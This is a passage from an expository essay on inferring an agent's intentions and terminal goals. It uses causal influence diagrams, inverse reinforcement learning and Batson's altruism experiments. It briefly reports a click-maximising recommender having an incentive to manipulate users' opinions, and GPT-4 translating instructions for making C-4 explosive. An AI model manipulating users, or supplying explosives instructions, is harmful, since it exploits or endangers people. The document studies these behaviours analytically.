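Researchers in AI safety have worked out a version of these ideas for predicting what a program will try to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams. These show the agent's decision, the agent's utility and the variables in between, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A decision tree shows the order of events, whereas a causal diagram shows what each variable depends on. Here is one for lunch:

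- lunch → taste → utility
- lunch → nutrients → health → utility
- lunch → washing-up

To find out whether nutrients matter to the agent's decision, we suppose that she makes her usual choice but gets the nutrients she would have had from the other meal. Everything that doesn't depend on nutrients stays as it was. If her expected utility changes, and this is true for every best way of choosing, she has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on nutrients. In symbols, the condition is

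E[U with N set to N_d] ≠ E[U]

where U is her utility, N is the nutrients she gets and N_d is what N would have been if she had made the alternative decision d.

Agent B normally takes the vegetables and gets −1 + 5 = 4. If we keep the vegetables' taste but give her only the nutrients in ice cream, her utility falls to −1, so she has an incentive to control her nutrients. Agent C has one too, since her utility would fall from 7 to 2. Agent A has none, since she would get 3 in either case. Every lunch leaves some washing-up, but none of the three has an incentive to control it, because it has no effect on their utility.

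Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, and she would cure her students if she could. But no arrow runs from her decision to their illness, so her wish for healthy students can't be a reason for her choice.

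A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. Agent A's lunch affects her health, but health has no weight in her utility, so she has no incentive to control it. The word "instrumental" can also be misleading, because it describes the *control* of a variable, not the variable itself. Agent B has an instrumental control incentive on health as well as on nutrients, although she wants health for its own sake. We can tell from the diagram that nutrients are the means, because they affect her utility only through her health, whereas health affects it directly.

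In this diagram, the cook removes the arrow from lunch to nutrients in both the equal-consequence and dead-end tests. The pill gives the diner a full supply of nutrients with either meal, and the nutrient-free vegetables leave her without them whichever meal she picks. Her nutrients no longer depend on her decision, so she can choose between the meals only by taste. In the separation test, the cook keeps the arrow but reverses its effect, so she gets the nutrients only if she does *not* take the vegetables.

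Cutting a path can also change a program's incentives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program designed to recommend posts that get as many clicks as possible. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence the clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the program may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. There would then be no path from the user's opinions to the program's utility, so the program would have no incentive to change them. The prediction must leave out any effect of earlier posts on those opinions, or the path remains.

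The method uses only the diagram's arrows, so it can't show which of two incentives is stronger. The person drawing the diagram must already know what causes what. They must also know what the agent's utility depends on, which is what a forced-choice test is meant to find out.

Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on the same kind of path, from the decision through the outcome to the utility. Their rule about the smallest set of outcomes also sorts agents A, B and C correctly:

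- Agent A would be just as happy with ice cream if she enjoyed its taste as much as that of vegetables, so she intends only the taste.
- Agent B would prefer ice cream if it made her healthy, by 7 to 4, so she intends only the health.
- Agent C gets 7 from vegetables. Ice cream that made her healthy would be worth 6, and ice cream whose taste she enjoyed as much as that of vegetables would be worth 2. She would need both improvements to be just as happy with it, so she intends both the taste and the health.

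### What the tests assume

Ward and colleagues prove that an observer can infer an agent's intentions from how it responds when he fixes an outcome, if the agent always makes the best choice in every altered environment and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. No person or program fully meets this standard. But even with an agent that did, the cook's tests would depend on four premises:

- the agent knows that the experimenter has cut the link;
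- the option really is forced;
- the values of a state and its consequences add up;
- cutting the link doesn't change what the agent wants.

If the agent doesn't know about the cut, she may keep her original choice for the wrong reason. Suppose agent B gives the cook's pill a probability p of working. Ice cream with the pill is then worth 2 + 5p to her, and the vegetables are still worth 4, so she switches only if p is greater than 0.4. If p is lower, she will keep eating vegetables, and an observer will wrongly conclude that she enjoys them.

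Forcing an option is difficult because an agent can often get the other branch later. If agent C expects vegetables for supper, she loses little by taking the crackers and the pill at lunch, so her choice no longer shows that she ranks health above vegetables. An agent can also fail to complete either branch. In the maze with two equally short routes, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested failed to reach the goal in almost 29% of runs.

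Assuming that values add up is a problem if, for example, a diner enjoys vegetables only when she knows they are doing her good. Removing the nutrients would then reduce her reward from the vegetables. The cook can check for this by running both the equal-consequence test and the dead-end test. If the diner chooses vegetables in one test and ice cream in the other, either her values don't add up or one of the other premises has failed.

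Ward and colleagues give an example in which changing the situation may have changed what the agent wanted. They asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they repeated the request but added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the equal-consequence test, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives, because it refused when told the user already had that knowledge.

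Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along what the text was, and the mention of C-4 may have changed what it was trying to do, by making it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. A better test would name C-4 in both requests and vary only whether the user claimed to know how to make it. If the model refused both times, the mention of C-4, rather than the user's knowledge, probably caused its original refusal.

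## Measuring how much a state is wanted for itself

The cook's tests show which reward is larger, but not by how much. Agent C's rewards are 5 for health and 2 for vegetables, so she takes the crackers and the pill over nutrient-free vegetables. She would make the same choice if the rewards were 5 and 4.9. To learn how strongly an agent wants a state for its own sake, an observer has to measure the gap between the rewards. Amin and Singh describe a way to do this by repeatedly changing the environment and watching what the agent does each time.

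The setup assumes an experimenter who controls everything about the environment except the agent's rewards. He decides where each action takes the agent, and with what probability.

### Staying in one state for good

The experimenter first forces the agent to choose which of two states to settle in forever. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and another moves it to the other state. If the agent stays, this shows that its current state has at least as high a reward as the other.

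This works because a state that leads only to itself has no other consequences. The total value of such a state is r/(1 − γ), where r is its reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Both states' rewards are divided by the same 1 − γ, so the discount factor doesn't affect the comparison.

The dental patient's rewards are 0 for being at home with a bad tooth, −1 for being in the chair and 10 for having a sound tooth. She books appointments, but she would choose staying at home forever over staying in the chair forever. This choice is a dead-end test that removes every later state, including those nobody thought of. In theory, it even shows that agent D, who eats vegetables for her mother's approval, doesn't want them for themselves. No approval can follow if she never stops eating them, though in practice a cook couldn't set up this choice without knowing about her mother.

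The experimenter finds the best state by pairing off all the states, keeping the winners and pairing those off again until one is left. Keeping the losers instead gives the worst state. One environment can hold all the pairs of a round at once, so seven rounds are enough to find the best of 100 states.

### Halving the interval

The experimenter now sets the worst state's reward at 0 and the best state's at 1, and measures every other state against a gamble between them. The agent can stay in its current state forever, or take the gamble and stay forever in whichever state it gets. If the chance of the worst state is α, the gamble is worth 1 − α on this scale. Economists have measured utility with gambles of this kind since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s.

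Suppose the state's true reward is 2/3, which the experimenter doesn't know. He starts with even odds. Whenever the agent stays, he makes the gamble more attractive, and whenever it gambles, he makes the gamble less attractive, each time halving the range that remains:

| Chance of the worst state | Worth of the gamble | Agent's choice | Range left for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | stays | 0.5 to 1 |
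| 0.25 | 0.75 | gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | stays | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.3125 | 0.6875 | gambles | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

After four choices he knows the reward to within about 0.06. If he went on, the chance of the worst state would approach 1/3, where the agent is indifferent between staying and gambling.

For the dental patient, the chair is the worst state and a sound tooth is the best. Being at home scores 1/11, or about 0.09, because it is one point above the chair on a scale spanning 11 points. She would be indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of the chair and a 1 in 11 chance of a sound tooth.

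Amin and Singh prove that for d states and a precision of ε, the whole procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments. Doubling the number of states or halving ε therefore adds only a couple of environments. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

That figure counts environments, and in each one the experimenter must learn what the agent would do in every state. If he could observe only one choice at a time, the same search would take more than 800 choices. The agent must also make no mistakes and value a gamble at its average payoff. A person who dislikes gambling would stay too often, so the experimenter would overestimate her reward for staying.

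### Building walls

Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over an agent's world. For example, a psychologist can move the walls of a maze, but she can't make a mouse jump from one corner to the opposite corner.

In one example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square, x. It may want only x, or it may also want another square, y, but less, and pass through y when this doesn't make the journey longer. A single maze can't show which is true. In another maze, the agent's route shows that y has a reward of its own. In a third, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y.

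The third maze also lets the psychologist put a lower bound on how much the agent wants y relative to x. Suppose the agent stays wherever it ends up, wants no other squares and has a discount factor of 0.8. It goes to y instead of waiting seven more steps for x, so the reward for y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times the reward for x. The psychologist could narrow down the ratio by varying the distances.

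Amin and Singh tested the idea on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They scored the method by its largest error on any single square.

With a single maze, they tried more than a thousand combinations of mazes and settings for Ng and Russell's rule of thumb. The best still had an error above 5, over half the largest reward on the grid. They then had a program choose a series of mazes. Each time, it searched for the maze that would rule out the most remaining rewards even if the agent responded in the least helpful way. After 25 mazes, its average error was 0.27. With mazes picked at random, the lowest error after 25 mazes was 0.97, which the program matched after 16.

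The difference matters because the smaller rewards were only 1. With an error of 0.97, an observer could mistake a square the agent wants for one it doesn't care about. An error of 0.27 is small enough for the observer to tell them apart. However, the simulated agent always made the best choice, and in these runs the observer saw what it would do from every square.

### When two environments are enough

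Agents that sometimes slip reveal more with each choice they repeat, because under the logistic rule the frequency of a choice depends on the size of the difference behind it. An observer could therefore serve agents A, B and C many ordinary lunches, then many lunches with nutrient-free vegetables, and compare how often they take the vegetables over the ice cream:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
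|---|---|---|---|
| How often she takes ordinary vegetables | 88% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Difference in total value this implies | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| How often she takes nutrient-free vegetables | 88% | 5% | 73% |
| Difference in total value this implies | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Reward for health | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The bottom row is the difference at the ordinary lunch minus the difference at the other lunch. The lunches differ only in whether the vegetables bring health, so any total value lost at the other lunch must have come from health.

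Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that choose by a logistic rule and whose rewards depend on the state and the action taken in it. In a single environment, an observer can assign any total values to the states and always find rewards that fit both those values and the agent's behaviour. The behaviour therefore leaves n numbers free when there are n states.

If the same agent acts in a second environment, the rewards have to fit there as well. This gives one equation for each state and action, so n states and k actions give nk equations. The 2n unknowns are the total values of the states in each environment. When the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the equations determine everything except a constant added to all the rewards. Two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough, because a less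 patient agent gives less weight to later rewards.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of independent equations. For two environments, the rank must be 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. They prove that the rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if this condition holds, and they extend it to three or more environments.

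The agent's choices at the two kinds of lunch don't identify all of her rewards in this sense. She eats exactly one dish each time, so adding 100 to the reward for each dish would change none of her choices. The observer learns how the two foods compare and what health is worth to her, but not whether she would rather eat either food than nothing.

Some rewards cannot be inferred from an agent's choices, however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when part of the state, such as the weather, is unaffected by the agent's actions or by the rest of the state. Alice may love or hate rain, and may carry an umbrella because of it, but an extra reward for every rainy day would not change her choices, since she cannot make it rain. To find out whether she wants rain for its own sake, an experimenter has to offer her a way of getting it.

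Two environments may be enough in theory but too similar to be of much use. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the observed frequencies may then become large errors in the estimated rewards. Suppose the cook's second batch of vegetables still brings health nine times out of ten. The difference in total value changes by only a tenth of the reward for health, so the observer must multiply the change by ten to find the reward, and an error of 0.1 in the change becomes an error of 1 in the reward.

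### Choosing which environment to use next

The most recent work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), covers how an experimenter should use a limited number of observations. The experimenter has a fixed list of environments and can observe an expert's behaviour in any of them. The method tries each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the rewards, then picks whichever environment is expected to provide the most new information.

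They judge an estimate by how much worse the expert would do if she acted on the estimated rewards instead of her own, in the environment where that loss is greatest. They prove that after the initial round, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this loss. The length of the list affects only how long the initial round takes. But if none of the listed environments gives information about some part of the rewards, more demonstrations won't help estimate that part.

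In one test, a simulated expert walked through mazes of 49 squares, three of which had rewards. The program could choose from 100 mazes. A version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. After about 60 demonstrations, the full method caught up with the version that skipped the round, which suggests that the initial round the proof requires is longer than necessary in practice.

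The program often chose mazes with no solution. With walls around all three goals, the expert wandered evenly over the squares she could reach. She would have gone more often to any square she wanted more, so those squares had equal rewards, and any preference she had shown among them in earlier mazes came from where they led. The cook's nutrient-free vegetables also put the goal out of reach to see what else attracts the agent.

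In another test, Villin and colleagues applied the learned rewards to 1,000 new environments. When the environments on the original list differed enough from one another, actively choosing among them cut the worst loss by about a third compared with taking them in turn, and by about half compared with using only one. When they all revealed the same information, choosing among them had no advantage. All the environments were small simulations, and the program was given the degree of randomness in the expert's choices.

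### The missing zero

All these methods leave an added constant undetermined, which is a problem if the question is whether an agent wants a state for itself *at all*. Amin and Singh's scale resembles the Celsius scale, which sets water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. A state that scores 0 may still have a positive reward, just as water at 0°C still contains heat.

The dental patient's scores are 0 for the chair, 0.09 for home and 1 for the sound tooth. Her actual rewards are −1, 0 and 10. Another patient, with rewards of 4, 5 and 15, would enjoy the chair but get the same three scores and make the same choices as the first patient in every environment made of these states. The experimenter can tell that both prefer home to the chair, and that this gap is a tenth of the gap between home and a sound tooth, but not which of them enjoys the chair.

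To answer that, he needs a neutral state, one that the agent neither wants nor minds for its own sake. Crackers were the neutral state in the separation test, where we assumed that everyone's reward for them was 0. If a diner takes nutrient-free vegetables over crackers, her reward for vegetables is higher than her reward for crackers. But we can't conclude that she wants vegetables for themselves unless we also know that she doesn't dislike crackers.

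Choices alone can't show that a state is neutral, because calling it neutral already assumes where zero lies. The experimenter can try several candidates, such as sleeping, sitting in a quiet room or eating something bland. If the diner prefers the vegetables to all of them, someone who still denies that she wants vegetables must hold that she dislikes every candidate. Ending everything isn't necessarily neutral either, even though no rewards come afterwards, because the agent might dread the end or welcome it. Mathematicians who give the end a reward of 0 do so by convention.

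Forced choices make this harder when they exclude having neither dish, which may be the nearest thing to a neutral state. The experimenter can restore that option by making the diner choose between nutrient-free vegetables and no lunch, but he then has to account for the hunger that having no lunch would cause.

The unit of measurement also makes agents hard to compare. Amin and Singh give every agent's best state a score of 1, so a fanatic and a person with mild tastes can have identical scores. Cao and colleagues fix the unit by assuming that the observer knows how random the agent's choices are. Without that knowledge, the observer can't distinguish an agent who cares a lot from one who cares a little but rarely makes mistakes, because both almost always choose the better option.

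### Rewards for steps

So far, each reward has depended only on the state, or on the state and the action taken in it. If rewards can also depend on the next state, an experimenter can't identify them with any number of environments, because changing which states follow which doesn't reveal potential shaping.

The dentist's chair shows why even being trapped there for ever doesn't help. Let γ be 0.9, and give the chair a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The patient now gets an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points when she sits down. Each further moment in the chair costs her 10 − 9 = 1 point, and getting up costs 10. If she stays for ever, the later losses add up after discounting to

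0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

which exactly cancels the 9 points for sitting down. The losses also cancel the 9 points if she gets up sooner.

One patient dislikes the chair, and the other gets a thrill from sitting down but suffers for it afterwards. They will behave alike in every environment the experimenter can build, as long as both discount the future at the same rate. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas et al., 2022) proves that the same holds for agents that choose by the logistic rule.

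A change in patience would reveal the difference. If both patients' discount factors became 0.5 and their rewards stayed the same, the losses for staying in the chair would total only 1, and the thrill-seeker would gain 8 points by sitting down for ever. But an experimenter can rarely change how patient someone is without also changing her tastes.

Amin and Singh instead assume that rewards depend only on the state, while Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues allow them to depend on the action as well. Either assumption rules out the thrill-seeker's rewards, because the same action in the same state must earn the same amount wherever it leads. In a single environment, an observer could still average her thrills and losses into a reward for each action, but those averages would no longer fit once he changed where the actions lead.

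The assumption that ends are states is natural for health or the taste of vegetables, but less so for a climber who wants to *reach* the summit and has no wish to be there. Her end is the step from one state to another, so a method that assigns value only to states will attribute the value of that step to the wrong thing.

### What control is worth to people

A person may insist on making a decision herself because she expects better results or because she likes deciding. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised an experiment to separate these motives and measure how much people value deciding for itself.

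Participants worked in pairs on a project that could succeed or fail. One member of each pair could keep the right to choose the project or hand that right to her partner. Whoever held the right also decided how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The member who started with the right stated the lowest effort her partner would have to put in for her to hand it over.

At that point, she is indifferent between two gambles. In one she decides, and the chance of success depends on her own effort. In the other her partner decides, and the chance depends on his. If she cares only about results, the two gambles must be equally good. If she likes being in charge, her partner's gamble has to be better to make up for the control she gives up.

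In a later part of the experiment, participants valued the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached to either. Each participant stated the sure amount of money that she considered as good as each lottery. Suppose one of them values the gamble from her own project at 100 and the one from her partner's at 115. She was indifferent between them when the first included control, so

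100 + worth of control = 115

and keeping control was worth 15 to her. This is the formula for total value again, with control as the state and the lottery as what follows it. Her attitude to risk doesn't distort the answer much, because it affects both her choice of the lowest acceptable effort and her prices. An honest mistake about that effort would, since a participant who demanded too much of her partner out of confusion would seem to love control.

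Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond the benefits they brought. This extra value is measured in money and can be read as the difference between deciding and having one's partner decide. That reading requires no neutral state, but it doesn't show whether participants value either option positively or negatively. A participant may enjoy being in charge, or she may be indifferent to it and hate having someone else in charge of her.

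*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) reports experiments in France and Japan that measured how much of the value of control came from wishes for independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, and of the three motives only self-reliance had a significant effect. This counts against the idea that people keep control mainly to escape a partner's decisions. It also suggests that control is terminal relative to money but may still be partly a means, if these participants wanted it in order to rely on themselves.

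## Experiments on whether people help for the other's sake

Crumpler and Grossman removed the charity's gain from a gift and found that many people still gave. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, spent several decades testing the reverse, whether people would still help when he removed what they stood to gain.

Suppose a woman sees a stranger in pain and helps him. His relief may be her ultimate goal, or a means to some goal of her own, such as ending the distress she feels at seeing him. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to increase someone else's welfare, and egoistic if its ultimate goal is to increase one's own. A helper who feels pleased afterwards may still have an altruistic motive, because the pleasure may be a by-product of reaching her goal. Altruism doesn't require sacrifice either, so hugging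 a sad friend can be altruistic.

Universal egoism is the claim that all our motives are selfish. If it is true, we can get people to help each other only by giving them a selfish reason. Batson concludes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that we have other ways to encourage helping besides "the carrots and sticks of egoism".

### One equation with two unknowns

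Batson and Shaw explain the method with a story about two colleagues. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may be broke and hoping he will take her to a concert at the weekend. Frank can't tell which from her behaviour, a problem Batson and Shaw compare to one equation with two unknowns. After lunch, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets to the concert, and she walks past Frank to invite John. This is an equal-consequence test because she can now go to the concert with or without Frank. Frank can infer from her choice that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

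An experimenter can arrange the same thing on purpose, though only for goals he has thought of.

Batson applied the method to the known fact that people are more likely to help someone they feel empathy for. By empathy he meant feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards a person in need. He distinguished it from personal distress, which is feeling upset, anxious or alarmed. Psychologists can increase empathy by asking people to imagine how the person in need feels, or by making that person seem similar to them.

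Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for someone in need gives people the ultimate goal of relieving that need. An egoist who accepts that empathy increases helping has to explain the increase by some benefit to the helper.

### The experiment with electric shocks

The most popular egoistic explanation is that empathy is unpleasant and people help to make it stop. Batson, Duncan and colleagues tested this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). In their first experiment, 44 women students watched a recording of Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while trying to do a task. The women believed that Elaine was another student and that they were watching her live on closed-circuit television, but she was working for the experimenters.

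Elaine clearly found the shocks very uncomfortable. After her second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. The assistant giving the shocks suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would.

The experimenters varied two things:

- To vary empathy, they showed each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either very similar to the observer's own, which the experimenters knew from an earlier session, or very different.
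- To vary escape, they told some observers that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the others that they would be free to go.

There were 11 women in each of the four groups. This is how many agreed to take the shocks:

| | Escape easy | Escape difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High empathy | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

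Let r be the value to an observer of no longer having to watch, c how bad taking the shocks would be for her, and w the value to her of everything else that helping brings, including Elaine's relief if the observer cares about it. If escape is difficult, only helping ends the watching, so she helps when r + w is greater than c. If escape is easy, she gets r whether or not she helps, so she helps only when w is greater than c.

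Most of the low-empathy women helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching Elaine in pain, and most left when they could. We would expect this if they helped mainly to stop seeing her pain. The high-empathy women helped about equally often in both conditions, so most of them must have had some other reason to help.

Each group had only about eleven women. If easier escape made no difference to the low-empathy women, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about one time in 25. The groups were also too small to rule out a slight effect of escape on the high-empathy women. However, Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments with this design and report that all of them had the same result. Together, these experiments used more than one kind of need and more than one way of making escape easy.

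One experiment from 1983 departed from the pattern by design. The researchers told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. A high enough c will stop anyone from helping, whatever w is, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis. But a refusal can then always be attributed to a high c, so the evidence for altruism has to come from cases in which people help when an egoist would leave.

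It also has to come from something inside w. That could be Elaine's relief, but it could also be avoiding guilt, earning praise or one of several other benefits to the helper. Batson and his colleagues spent the next decade trying to remove these benefits to the helper.

### Blame and guilt

Observers who leave rather than help Elaine may expect other people to think badly of them. An egoist can explain why empathy affects helping by adding that people have learned to expect more blame for refusing to help someone they feel sorry for.

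In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this by letting some people refuse in secret. Women students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus objectively on how she conveyed her message. They then unexpectedly invited each student to meet Janet and asked how much time she would spend with Janet over the next month.

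In the secret condition, the reader believed that nobody else would ever see Janet's notes. She replied in a sealed envelope, and Janet would not learn of the invitation unless she accepted it. In the public condition, both the experimenter and Janet would know if she refused. The reading notes *doris and stitch moral psychology* give the average amounts of help offered:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
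|---|---|---|
| Others would know of a refusal | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Nobody would know | 1.29 | 2.44 |

Empathy raised the average amount of help offered by 1.15 in the secret condition, where nobody would know, and by 1.04 in the public one. If empathy worked through fear of blame, it should have had no effect in secret. Neither hypothesis explains why people offered more help in secret, but fear of blame would have led them to offer less.

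Guilt is harder to remove, because a person knows what she has done even if nobody else does. Batson and colleagues (1988) gave people a good excuse for not helping. In one study, participants could pledge time to help a young woman on a form that showed how seven other students had responded. On some forms five of the seven had pledged, and on others only two had. Low-empathy participants were less likely to help when most others had refused, but high-empathy participants helped at a high rate either way.

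In a cleverer study, participants watched someone react badly to shocks and could volunteer to take the rest themselves, but volunteers had to pass a test first. The experimenters told some participants that most students passed and others that most failed. Someone who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer and make little effort on a test she thinks is hard, since nobody can blame her for failing it, but someone who wants to stop the shocks has to pass. Low-empathy participants did worse on the test when they thought it was hard, while high-empathy participants did better.

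This is good evidence because the two goals called for different amounts of effort, and a participant who held back could still look and feel generous. But all the studies of guilt depend on the assumption that an excuse reduces it. Batson and Shaw defend this assumption by arguing that self-reproach is unpleasant, so most people will take any chance to avoid it. If empathy makes people feel guilty however good their excuse, these studies can't distinguish guilt from altruism as the motive for helping.

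### Praise and pleasure

Perhaps people help in order to feel proud or be praised. Only the helper earns these rewards, so someone who wants them should be disappointed if another person helps first.

Batson and colleagues led participants to expect an easy, safe chance to spare someone electric shocks. Half then learned that they would not get the chance. In each half, some learned that the person had escaped the shocks by luck. High-empathy participants felt better when the person escaped than when he didn't, whether or not they had helped bring it about. This counts against the idea that their motive for helping was a wish for pride or praise.

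This evidence doesn't count against another possible motive, the pleasure of seeing someone else's relief. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed in 1989 that people help to gain this "empathic joy", and tested the idea by telling some participants that they would never hear how their help had turned out. Those participants would have no reason to help if they wanted only the joy.

Empathy increased helping with or without the news, which suggests that people did not help just for the joy. However, a check showed that the experimenters had failed to vary empathy, so they regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress each reported. In this analysis, empathy made no difference when no news would follow, as the joy hypothesis implies. Batson and Shaw think this measure was unsuitable, but they don't put much confidence in the experiment either way.

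In a different test by Batson's group, participants heard an interview with a person in need and chose whether to hear a second interview with her or one with somebody else. Supposed experts had put her chance of being much better by the second interview at 20%, 50% or 80%. People looking for joy should choose her more often as the odds improve. In two experiments, high-empathy participants chose her more often than low-empathy participants did, but did not choose her more often as her odds improved.

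This shows that they wanted news of her even when it was likely to be bad. It is less direct evidence about helping, since nobody in these experiments had a chance to help. In their book *Unto Others* (1998), the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober examined Batson's work and argued that it had not ruled out the joy hypothesis.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. If so, they shouldn't need to help when something else is about to cheer them up anyway. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, describes how Batson and colleagues tested this in 1989. They told participants to expect a short video, which for some would be of a type known to cause "strong feelings of happiness and pleasure" and for others of a type that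 causes mild sadness. Each participant named a film or programme of the right type, and the experimenter assured her that the video was of the same sort.

High-empathy participants who expected the happy video still tended to help. Schaller and Cialdini had run a similar experiment in 1988 and claimed support for their own view, but they admitted the evidence was weak.

### A sense of oneness

Cialdini and colleagues took another approach in 1997, arguing that people help those with whom they feel at one. If I don't distinguish between myself and the person I help, helping them is no more altruistic than saving for my old age.

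Cialdini and colleagues measured oneness in two ways. Participants chose the pair of circles that best described their relationship with the person in need, from seven pairs that overlapped to different degrees. They also rated on a seven-point scale how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In three studies, the researchers found that oneness accounted for helping and that empathy had no effect of its own.

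Batson and colleagues replied the same year that these studies had methodological flaws, and ran two experiments designed to avoid them. In these experiments, empathy clearly did contribute to helping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* raises a more basic objection. Helping would be selfish only if the helper believed that she and the victim were literally the same person, not just alike or close. Choosing two overlapping circles doesn't express that belief. May points out elsewhere that someone who really thought he existed in two separate bodies would most naturally be considered delusional.

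So even if Cialdini and colleagues were right about the cause of helping, they did not show that the helping was selfish. Their work does raise the possibility that, in the experiment with Elaine, making her seem similar to the observers increased their sense of closeness to her as well as their empathy. The results don't show which of the two led them to help.

### Distress that lasts

The shock experiment depends on the assumption that a woman who leaves the room will stop feeling distressed. A woman who feels a lot for Elaine may remain distressed after leaving, even if one who feels little for her does not. Few people would expect to forget about their mother if they walked away while she was in grave distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this objection from suggestions that Hoffman and Hornstein made in 1991.

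When escape is easy, the low-empathy observer gets relief, r, whether or not she helps, so r cancels. The high-empathy observer gets r only if she helps, because otherwise she will keep thinking about Elaine at home. She will therefore help in both conditions for her own relief, and the results in the table would look the same as if she were helping for Elaine's sake.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, answered this by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the person in need. High-empathy participants still helped when they expected this to be fairly easy. Batson's chapter *Premature Release of the Prime* reports that both of Stocks's experiments supported altruism. It adds that, according to other research, leaving the room had been enough for people in the original studies to stop thinking about the person in need.

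This is the right test because it equalises what the egoist says people want, not just something that usually produces it. It depends on participants believing what they are told about their own future thoughts. A participant who doubts that she will forget is in the same position as agent B with a pill she doesn't trust.

Sober and Wilson had a related objection to the experiment with the happy video. They argued that someone saddened by a particular person's suffering may not expect just any pleasant experience to cure her sadness. She may still help to improve her own mood, because only the other person's recovery will restore it.

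Batson replied that this was the old explanation about escaping from distress, which his experiments had already disposed of. May, who is on Batson's side about egoism, finds this reply inadequate: if people expect the sadness to stay with them when they leave, easy escape won't reduce helping. Instead he asks what exactly these helpers would have to want and believe, and considers three possibilities:

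- *They want to feel better and think the video won't work as well as helping.* But the experimenters had promised them a video of a kind that they themselves had named as cheering, and had checked that they expected it to improve their mood.
- *They want to feel better and think that only helping will work.* May finds this implausible, since most people know many ways to cheer themselves up. He compares it to a group who choose to watch a comedy after hearing a joke. It is more natural to suppose that the joke made them want a comedy than that it convinced them nothing else could entertain them.
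- *They want to be relieved of this particular sadness by this particular person's being helped.* This fits the results, but May argues that it isn't egoism. Such a desire is satisfied only if the other person benefits, so her benefit is part of what the helper ultimately wants.

May's argument works against the last possibility, but partly because of how he defines egoism. The second possibility seems stronger than he allows. A person can know many ways to improve her mood and still expect a specific worry, such as worry about a relative in surgery, to last until its cause is gone. To test this, an experimenter would have to offer relief from that worry without helping the victim. Stocks and colleagues came close to doing this, so their result is a better answer to Sober and Wilson than the happy video was.

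May also accepts that the data fit more than one non-egoistic explanation. A helper may simply want Elaine to be relieved, or she may want to be the one who is relieved by Elaine's relief, and nobody has yet separated these two desires.

### Several selfish motives at once

Batson's group mostly ruled out egoistic motives one at a time. Cialdini objected in 1991 that people may have several such motives, and that a different one may explain the helping in each experiment.

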